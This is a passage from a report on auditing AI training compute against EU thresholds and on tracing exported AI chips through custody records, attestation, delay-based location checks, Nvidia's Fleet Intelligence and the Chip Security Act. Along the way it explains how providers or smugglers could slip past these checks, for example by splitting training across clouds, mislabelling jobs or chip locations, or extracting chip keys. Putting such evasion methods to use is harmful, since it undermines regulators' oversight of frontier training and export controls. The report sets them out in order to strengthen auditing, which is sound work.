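The peak speed can also be wrong. Chips are typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation the same at any precision. If Northlake had trained entirely with 8-bit numbers and reached 40% of the higher speed, its total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor therefore has to check which number format the training software used.

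### Estimating from the model

The other formula uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed in training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about four. If Northlake's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 13.7 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

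6 × 10^11 × 1.37 × 10^13 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula is fairly accurate for ordinary language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report that it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that accounts for long texts.

Using the wrong inputs can cause much larger errors. D includes every pass through the training data, even when the text is repeated. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. An auditor who used the size of the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. P should include only the parameters used for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are only some of the total. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, counting all of them makes the estimate ten times too high.

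The two formulas may also agree for a trivial reason. Developers often report a measure called model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens processed per second with the most the chips could theoretically process. In effect, they calculate:

U = 6PD ÷ (N × L × H)

Putting this U into the hardware formula gives 6PD again, so the two totals match even if the token count is wrong. For an independent comparison, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from counters on the chips. The auditor also has to check what the counters measure, because some tools report the share of time a chip was doing anything, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs only 40% of the operations it could.

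### What the European total includes

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table lists the main cases.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the provider starts from or merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
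| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with discarded results | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Whether a developer counts discarded samples can determine whether its model crosses the threshold. Suppose Northlake used another model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text and kept the best tenth. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token, so this used 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the training run gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If Northlake counted only the text it kept, it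 would declare 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Experts disagree about this rule. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the computation used to generate reusable training data, partly because a developer that bought the same data elsewhere would not have to count that computation. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. An auditor checking a declaration to the Commission would follow the Commission's rule and would therefore have to examine jobs that generated text as well as those that trained the model.

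The exclusions also make hardware records harder to use. A chip's counters record how many operations it performed but not whether they belonged to a failed experiment or to the final model. The auditor has to get that information from descriptions of the computing jobs, and a provider near the threshold has a reason to describe work as exploratory.

### Why two honest estimates can differ

Recomputation can make the two formulas give very different results. In the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass uses. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later.

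Recomputing all activations adds another forward pass, or two more operations per parameter for each token. The chips then perform about 8PD operations instead of 6PD, a third more. For Northlake's model, counters on the chips would show 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the model formula would still give 8.2 × 10^24. Both figures are correct, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The Commission excludes recomputation, so the lower figure applies.

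Partial recomputation could explain the difference between 40% and 50% utilisation in Northlake's case. If the chips recomputed three-quarters of the forward pass, they would perform 7.5PD operations, or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could check this in the training software's settings, which specify what to recompute. If the settings showed no recomputation, about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would remain unexplained, which is more than the 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP between Northlake's declaration and the threshold.

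### How closely estimates should agree

Erben and colleagues propose verifying a declared total by comparing several estimates. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the hardware and model estimates as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. In their comparison of 23 models, the average difference was a factor of about 1.4.

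A tenfold limit can expose only grossly false declarations. Northlake declares 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a second estimate anywhere between 8.2 × 10^23 and 8.2 × 10^25 would pass. But if the true figure were 22% higher than declared, the model would be over the 10^25 threshold, and even the Commission's 30% margin for estimates is wider than that. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction would show which side of the threshold a model is on only if it came out below 5 × 10^24 or above 2 × 10^25.

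An auditor with full records should be able to do better, because it does not have to guess the inputs. It can list the reasons for a gap, such as recomputation, long texts or a change of number format, and calculate how much each one contributes. It should then compare the unexplained remainder with the materiality level.

Erben and colleagues instead suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a kind of average that gives more weight to the lower one. This could hide an error. If the hardware records correctly showed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a faulty token count gave 6 × 10^24, the harmonic mean would be 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Finding out which estimate is wrong would be safer.

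The study also suggests estimating a model's training compute from its test results, since models trained with more compute tend to perform better. A regulator could use this for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. However, better algorithms also improve performance, so a surprisingly good model might be a reason to ask questions but would not prove that the provider used more compute than it declared.

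### Energy use

An auditor can also estimate compute from electricity use. Suppose each of Northlake's chips, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts on average. Over 60 days, 4,000 chips would use about 6.9 gigawatt-hours, and another 1,000 chips would add 1.7. An auditor would probably notice a difference that large in a bill that covered only this cluster, but might miss it in a quarterly bill for a building with many tenants.

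Energy is less useful for checking utilisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) explains that chips draw much more power when working than when idle, but that power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. Measuring each type of chip under known workloads could improve the estimate. Without such measurements, an electricity bill would be better evidence of how many chips were running than of whether they reached 40% or 50% of their peak speed.

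### What cloud companies can see

If Northlake rents its chips, the cloud company has its own records. Heim and colleagues used public information and interviews to work out what cloud companies usually collect.

| Type of data | Examples | Could the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Almost impossible |
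| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | To some extent, probably by slowing the work |
| Contents of the work | Code and training data | Cloud companies normally cannot inspect it |

Many companies already collect the first three types, and some collect the fourth. An auditor could therefore check N and L against the cloud company's bills, and perhaps estimate U from its data on each machine, without reading Northlake's code or text. This would be the most valuable comparison for Northlake's second model, because the utilisation figure would no longer come only from Northlake.

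A regulator may have difficulty getting cloud companies' records. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest a voluntary approach in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. An auditor could make this request a condition of taking the job and have the cloud company send the records directly. Comparing the records with the developer's declaration is less useful if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

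### Compute accounting

The comparisons so far concern one training run, while compute accounting covers everything a set of chips could have done.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to calculate total compute, which they call a compute budget. The theoretical budget is calculated from the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours available to the customer and an assumed utilisation. The empirical budget is calculated from measurements, such as counts of operations on each chip, data moving in and out of memory, traffic between machines and power use. The empirical budget is more precise but needs more access, while billing data is usually enough for the theoretical one.

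Suppose Northlake rented 6,000 H100s for 90 days and trained its second model on 4,000 of them for 60 days. The auditor calculates the available chip-hours, then subtracts each use that Northlake can document.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (6,000 chips for 90 days) | 12.96 |
| Declared training run | 5.76 |
| Running models for users | 2.90 |
| Research experiments | 1.80 |
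| Idle or under repair | 1.00 |
| Unexplained | 1.50 |

Next, the auditor converts the remainder into FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1.5 million chip-hours would be about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If this was extra training for the second model, its true total would exceed the EU threshold. The auditor would ask Northlake what the chips were doing and look for matching job logs, bills or repair records.

Sometimes an auditor can rule out a large training run from the total compute alone, without examining any jobs. A customer with 1,900 H100s running constantly at full speed could perform at most 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days with 16-bit numbers, so it could not have completed a training run above 10^25 FLOP on those chips in that period. For larger customers, the total only sets an upper limit on the size of any one run, and the auditor has to check how they divided the compute among jobs.

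### Choosing jobs for closer review

Some of the compute documented as research or work for users could really be training. Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud company focus on customers with enough hardware to train a leading model. The company would collect their declarations about what they were running, check these with automatic classification, and follow up where the classification was uncertain.

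As with other risk-based sampling, an auditor should also take a random sample, to catch jobs that the software confidently put in the wrong category. In Northlake's case, 4.7 million chip-hours went to research and users. The auditor might want to detect 9 × 10^23 FLOP of misdescribed training, which is half the distance to the threshold, to leave room for other errors. At 40% utilisation, that training would take about 630,000 chip-hours, or 13% of the 4.7 million. If the auditor picked 21 of the 4.7 million chip-hours at random and reviewed the jobs they belonged to, the review would have a 95% chance of including some of the misdescribed training.

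In each review, the auditor could check how much data the job read, whether it saved changed weights, and whether another model later started from those weights. A job that only answered users' questions would normally leave the weights unchanged. The auditor should also review every job large enough to matter on its own, because there would be few of them.

### How well software can recognise training

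Workload classification means using measurements to work out what kind of job a chip is running. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. Running a model for users produces a less regular pattern because requests arrive at different times.

Heim and colleagues cite earlier classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy, but warn that real data centres are more varied than these experiments and that even a 5% error rate might be too high. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, with up to eight chips at a time. Their software separated training from other work with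 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. It was less reliable against some kinds of disguised training.

A sensor outside the chip can also identify the type of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished between training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

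A different approach checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fitted software only to recordings of the current a chip drew during permitted work, then flagged anything different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, 0.6% of periods when the chip was generating text and 0.1% of idle periods. The method would suit an audit because the auditor already has a declaration to test. However, the experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models that concern regulators.

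Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm of training in a whole site's total power draw. Chips in a large run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In five-minute observations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. The power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger an alarm, so the method still needs testing at a real data centre.

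Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when training jobs are rare. Suppose a cluster runs 5,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the software would flag almost all 20, but also about 152 others, so only about one flagged job in nine would be training. If the auditor first set aside small jobs and 200 remained, including the 20, the software would raise only five or six false alarms. Filtering by size first would save the auditor a lot of work, but it could miss a training project split into many small jobs.

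These classifiers also do not follow the EU's counting rules. A classifier would correctly label the generation of private training text as running a model, but the Commission counts that computation towards the new model's total. Nor do classifiers measure the size of the training jobs they recognise, so the auditor would still need compute accounting and could use the classifier to help decide which jobs to add up.

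### Training split across several providers

A developer can also spread its training across several cloud companies. Suppose it needs 4,000 H100s for 60 days at 50% utilisation, or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and wants each company to see much less than the threshold.

A customer could train a model on 4,000 H100s at one company for 20 days, then move the partly trained model to a second company and a third. Each company would see only about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total compute used, partly to catch this. At 50% utilisation, 4,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 59 days, so each company could report that the customer had enough hardware for a large run, even if the customer left early.

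Splitting the work in parallel is harder to notice. If the developer rented 1,000 chips from each of four companies for all 60 days, each company would see a quarter of the total compute and a quarter of the speed. The four groups of chips would need to exchange results, and a cloud company might notice that traffic. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that newer training methods need much less communication. For example, the groups of machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

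Cloud companies could detect more of this by comparing customers, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes. They would need to recognise that four accounts belonged to one developer, which could be difficult if the developer hid its ownership behind shell companies. They would also have to share customer information with their competitors, so an authority or an auditor might be better placed to compare them.

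An auditor with access to the developer's model can also estimate compute with the 6PD formula, which uses the parameter and token counts and does not depend on where the training took place. If the developer disclosed only one of the four clouds, that company's records would show about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the formula would give 1.03 × 10^25. The fourfold gap would pass the tenfold test that Erben and colleagues propose, but it is too large for the normal difference between honest estimates, so the auditor should ask where the rest of the training took place.

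## Tracing chips from factory to data centre

An auditor who estimates compute from hardware needs to know how many chips the provider had, and an export auditor needs to know where those chips went. Both depend on traceability, the ability to follow an item's history and location through records. A chip's chain of custody is the documented sequence of its owners and locations. Tarn's record of the 512 H100s it sent to Johor covers one transfer in that sequence, and an auditor would also need records of the transfers before and after it.

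### Three custody models

Companies that sell certified timber, palm oil or recycled plastic use several custody models, which differ in how closely the records follow each item. In an identity-preserved model, each item or batch has its own record from origin to final user. In a segregated model, a company can mix certified items with one another but has to keep them apart from everything else. In a mass-balance model, it can mix certified and uncertified material, as long as it sells no more under the certified label than the amount of certified material it bought.

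Mass balance works for palm oil because buyers mostly care how much certified oil the industry produces, whichever bottle it ends up in. An export licence, by contrast, allows particular goods to go to a particular user. If a data centre in Johor secretly sold 500 licensed H100s to a buyer in China and replaced them with 500 second-hand ones, its total would still be 500, and only a list of serial numbers would reveal the exchange.

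Finished chips suit the identity-preserved model, which adds little work because server makers and operators already need serial numbers for warranty claims. Segregation could help as an extra measure. For example, an operator could keep the chips that serve Chinese customers in a separate hall where an auditor could count them. Balancing by quantity suits the stage before chips have individual numbers. A foundry knows roughly how many usable chips each wafer yields, so an auditor could compare the expected total with the number of chips the packaging company finished.

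### Balancing the stock

Even when every chip has a serial number, an auditor would probably start by checking whether the quantities balance, because this quickly shows whether the list of chips can be right. Suppose a cloud provider's books contain these entries for one quarter.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Received | + 4,000 |
| Transferred to other owners | − 1,500 |
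| Retired | − 200 |
| Stock on paper | 12,300 |
| Physical count | 12,050 |
| Unaccounted for | 250 |

If the chips are H100s, the 250 missing ones have a combined TPP of about 4 million, a third of the American threshold. The auditor would require a correction under the illustrative materiality bands.

The gap may have an innocent explanation. The provider may have recorded a delivery that was still on a lorry on the day of the count, sent faulty chips back to the manufacturer, or scrapped some without completing the paperwork. The people counting may have overlooked spares in a storeroom. But an employee may have sold the chips, or part of the delivery of 4,000 may have gone to another buyer on the way. If nobody counted the opening stock, the chips could have gone missing years ago.

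The auditor should check each explanation for missing chips against a record from outside the company. Suppose a count comes up 250 chips short. A carrier's receipts show that 140 arrived the day after the count, Nvidia's repair log lists another 70, and a recycler's certificate covers 25. The auditor would then carry the remaining 15 forward as missing.

Nuclear inspectors calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) in the same way:

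MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical stock at the start of the period, X is the additions, Y is the removals and PE is the physical stock at the end. For the cloud provider, this gives 10,000 + 4,000 − 1,700 − 12,050 = 250.

Inspectors treat the result differently depending on the kind of plant. A plant that processes powders or liquids almost always has a gap, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the combined measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 1 kg is unremarkable, but a gap of 8 kg needs an explanation. For plants that only handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the gap should be zero, according to the IAEA's glossary, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Chips are countable too, so the cloud provider cannot attribute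 the missing 250 to measurement uncertainty.

Even a matching total does not prove that every listed chip is present. If 100 of the 12,050 chips on the floor have serial numbers that are not in the books, then 350 listed chips are missing, not the 250 that the difference in totals suggests. The auditor has to compare the serial numbers on the two lists to discover this.

### Evidence at each step

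Different companies produce the evidence about a chip, and each kind covers only part of its life.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Chip maker, server maker | Which item a record refers to | The item's location; copied labels |
| Invoice | Seller | Who bought what, and when | Everything after the sale |
| Customs entry | Importer or exporter | What a company declared at a border | Moves within a country; false descriptions |
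| Installation record | Server maker or operator | Which rack a chip went into | Storage before installation; later removal |
| Repair record | Operator and chip maker | Why one serial number replaced another | Chips that never needed an official repair |
| Physical count | Auditor or inspector | Which items were present that day | The days before and after |
| Video walkthrough | Operator films, auditor directs | What the camera recorded | Anything off camera; staged scenes |
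| Cryptographic attestation | The chip, with a checking service | That a genuine chip answered | The chip's location; chips without power |
| Signal-delay check | The chip and a trusted server | That the chip is within a certain distance | Chips in transit or storage |

Paper records are most useful when they come from two companies with different interests. Tarn's invoice and the cloud provider's delivery note should both show 512 chips, and a mistake by either company would probably make them differ. The comparison is much less useful if the same people control both companies. Records can also use different units. A customs entry for Tarn's shipment might list 64 servers but not the chips inside, so it would look the same even if half the chips were missing.

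Repair records can suggest that a chip has been moved. If a chip that should be in Johor arrives at a repair centre from another country, the manufacturer has a serial number, a sender and a date. That would be a good reason to visit the site in Johor.

In a video walkthrough, an auditor directs an employee with a camera through the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes this as cheaper than an on-site inspection but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated video. An auditor could make faking harder by choosing racks during the call and asking the employee to open a server or switch on its locator light. On-site inspections are more reliable, but Avellar recommends reserving them for high-risk exports because they take a lot of labour.

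The largest gap in the electronic evidence is the time before installation. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so the auditor cannot check it remotely. If Tarn delivers its servers in December and the data centre has no electricity for them until April, the auditor has to rely on paperwork and physical checks for four months. The auditor could count the servers on arrival, put numbered seals on the crates and check the seals before installation. A deadline for switching on the chips would also help, because the provider could not claim indefinitely that missing chips were in storage.

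### How a chip proves its identity

A dishonest operator can copy a printed label onto another chip. Cryptographic attestation makes this substitution harder because the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key that the manufacturer placed inside it.

The process starts when a checking service sends the chip a random number. The chip measures its own firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and settings, and uses its secret key to sign the measurements together with the random number. The service then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. Because the random number is new each time, the operator cannot record a valid answer and replay it later.

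A successful check shows that a chip with a genuine key responded recently and had the expected firmware, but not where the chip was or who was using it.

The manufacturer may also be the only company able to run the check. Intel offers a service that verifies evidence from processors and GPUs together, but it sends the Nvidia GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. An auditor who used Intel's service for a second opinion would still depend on Nvidia to verify the GPU.

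Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A thief could then put the key in an ordinary computer, which would respond as if it were the chip. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

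### Location checks by signal delay

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists three technical approaches to location. A chip could contain a GPS receiver, answer signals from a tracking site, or use geofencing, which limits what the chip does outside a permitted area. GPS is a poor fit for data centres because its signals often cannot get through the walls and an operator could fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

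The alternative is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted "landmark" server at a known location. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore queries a chip in Johor and receives a reply two milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 km away. The round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum.

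The operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. If the operator placed another computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, that computer would still have to forward the question to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign the answer. If the operator had extracted the chip's key, however, the computer could sign the answer itself, so the delay check depends on the key staying secret.

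A delay check also gives only a rough location. It could not distinguish between two data centres in Johor, or even between Johor and Singapore. The time the chip takes to prepare its signature makes the result even less precise, because every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises two practical difficulties. Someone has to run trusted servers near every site being checked, and busy networks can delay answers from chips that are where they should be. The delays seem manageable, because a server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest answer. Congestion cannot make a distant chip answer faster than its distance allows.

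It is harder to interpret a chip that does not respond, because it may be in storage, under repair, behind a firewall or smuggled. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that regulators use location data to direct investigations and find missing chips. An auditor could use the data in the same way when checking a stock balance. If 11,600 of the cloud provider's 12,300 chips responded from the right area, the auditor could concentrate on the other 700, checking the storeroom and the repair log before sending anyone to count the racks.

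### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most prominent tool of this kind in use, although the company first presented it as a way for data centres to monitor their equipment. In December 2025, Nvidia described it as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It became generally available in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia's cloud service. The agent sends Nvidia the server's hardware details, power use and temperature, and how busy its chips are. The operator can see all its servers on a dashboard and download an inventory as a spreadsheet. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the agent updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours unless the operator changes these settings.

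For attestation, the agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's checking service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can appear in the inventory but cannot pass this test. For Tarn's 512 H100s, an auditor would therefore have only the details the agent reported. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, so the auditor could check what it is designed to do, but would still have to confirm that the operator had not installed an altered version.

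Nvidia's technical documents are much less clear about location. They describe "compute zones", groups of machines in the same place, such as a data centre or country. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, new machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer puts them in a zone. The operator can also enter a zone when enrolling a server, and change or delete it later, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page. A zone is therefore the customer's statement about location, so an operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Johor".

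Fleet Intelligence may also be able to work out which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a Reuters report of this feature, but the user guide does not describe it. Before relying on a location from the tool, an auditor should therefore ask whether it came from a delay check, an internet address or a label the customer typed in.

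The operator can also turn off the inventory or attestation, or unenrol a server so that it stops sending data. These features are normal in a management tool, since companies retire machines and change suppliers. Because of them, a chip's absence from the dashboard proves little, and the auditor needs the history of enrolments as well as the current list. The auditor should also get the inventory directly from Nvidia, because the operator could edit a downloaded spreadsheet.

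### The requirement of 30 November 2026

In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used Fleet Intelligence.

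On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Its statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, describes a tool with which customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that Nvidia will also continue visiting customers' sites after delivery. The company calls these visits post-shipment verifications, the term BIS uses for its own visits.

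The requirement lets Nvidia look for chips that were never enrolled. If it sold 5,000 chips to a neocloud and only 4,600 appear in Fleet Intelligence, it can ask about the other 400. Under a voluntary scheme, the customer could reply that it had chosen not to install the software on those machines. This comparison would require Nvidia to match the enrolled serial numbers with its sales records, including sales through server makers and distributors.

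It is still uncertain how strict the requirement will be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers. The requirement also appears to leave out universities and ordinary companies that buy chips for their own use.

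Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, which shows that the software works on a large number of machines and that some customers were willing to install it. The number is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Nvidia said in May it runs in its own cloud service. It is not clear from the published figure what share of Nvidia's exported chips the tool covers, how many of the covered chips support attestation, or how many are outside the United States.

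The number also doesn't measure how well the tool prevents diversion. Most customers enrolled while participation was voluntary, and a company reselling chips to China would have had little reason to join. Better evidence would be how many chips were sold to each group of customers, how many were enrolled, how many passed attestation, and what Nvidia found when it investigated the rest.

Fleet Intelligence is still a check by the supplier, which has a conflict of interest. A third-party auditor could use the results as evidence, but would need to compare some of them with a physical count.

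### Chip registries and transfer notices

A chip registry would be a central list of advanced chips, similar to a vehicle register, with the serial number, owner and location of each. Manufacturers would add each chip when they first sold it. Each later owner would notify the registry before passing the chip on.

If the cloud provider in Johor sold half of its 512 chips in March, for example, it would have to name the buyer and the new location. The registry could ask the buyer to confirm the transfer, and it would question any transfer that only one side reported.

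A registry would help auditors most in checking that a provider has declared all its chips, because they could compare the provider's list with one based partly on the manufacturer's records. If the registry contained 12,300 serial numbers for a provider that declared 11,000, the auditor would know that 1,300 chips needed an explanation.

A registry depends on what owners report. An owner who smuggles chips abroad will not file an honest notice, and the entry will keep showing the old location until someone checks. The registry would need a way to add chips sold before it began, and many second-hand sales would take place outside the United States. It would also reveal where companies keep valuable equipment, so auditors should probably see only the entries for the provider they are auditing.

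Most American proposals would require a narrower kind of notice. A version of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 included a duty for export licence holders to notify the government. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the bill would make an exporter tell BIS if a chip appeared outside its authorised destination. BIS would then learn of suspected problems but, without a transfer notice for every change of owner, would still have no complete list of lawful sales.

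### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The August 2025 version extended the deadline to one year and required the department to use technology that was already feasible.

Other drafts allowed methods without electronic tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) listed regular on-site audits or inventories, delay checks with landmark servers, and certificates from companies headquartered in the United States confirming that they could account for all their chips. The Commerce Department would first have had to determine that a certifying company kept secure control of the chips. A cloud provider could then have vouched for its own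 stock, which is a self-declaration rather than a third-party audit.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The approved version would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

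By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act was set to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law. Its effect on auditors would depend largely on the regulations that followed, because inventory monitoring could mean anything from an annual count to continuous software checks.

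### Objections and replies

Chip companies and their customers object to tracking partly on privacy grounds. The Atlantic Council replies that delay checks can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its user does. This is true of the check itself, which needs only the chip's identity and the timing of its response. But Fleet Intelligence can also report power use, temperature and how busy each chip is, and software like Rahman and Tajdari's can use such readings to recognise training. A customer could reasonably worry about sharing them with Nvidia. Operators can set the agent not to send performance readings, so a law could require only identity and location data.

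The security objection is that a tracking system could give hackers or a foreign government a way into the chips. Some foreign buyers may also fear that the United States could use it to switch their chips off. The IAPS paper gives some support to this concern by mentioning that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted locations. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, and that its monitoring software could read data but not change a chip's configuration. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that the checks could use existing functions through a software update and would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. But a software update can contain mistakes, and a service that holds the locations of many chips would be an attractive target. Independent security tests would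 be more convincing than assurances from either side.

Industry groups have also called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that software for location checks was technically feasible to develop. Nvidia now requires customers to use its tool to verify locations, which further weakens the industry's argument. But checking the location of an honest customer's chips is easier than detecting a smuggler trying to defeat the check, and the 100,000 enrolled GPUs provide little evidence about the harder task.

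The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and spend $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The estimate covers writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. The Atlantic Council warns that BIS would also need dedicated staff to respond to suspicious location data, which could arrive from chips around the world every day.

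The same estimate puts the cost to companies that do not need a licence below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant burden on the private sector. It gives no figure for what licence holders would spend on tracking or audits, because the law on such estimates does not treat licence conditions as mandates. Fleet Intelligence is free, but companies would still have to install it, deal with false alarms and possibly wait longer for approvals. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that the wider set of new rules was already time-consuming for honest customers in Malaysia. He added that his company would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval.

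The Atlantic Council suggests that an independent monitor work alongside BIS and the chip company to build trust between them. The monitor could receive the location data, report only discrepancies to BIS, and keep customers' other information from both BIS and the company. It would also need the manufacturer's sales records, because with the tracking data alone it could check only the chips that customers had chosen to enrol.

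## What checks on exported chips have found

Because there are no accredited export auditors, the evidence on how well checks work comes from government inspections, suppliers' counts and criminal cases. BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. These include visits before it grants a licence and post-shipment verifications. BIS rates a check "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or had no office at its stated address.

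### Checks in China and Hong Kong

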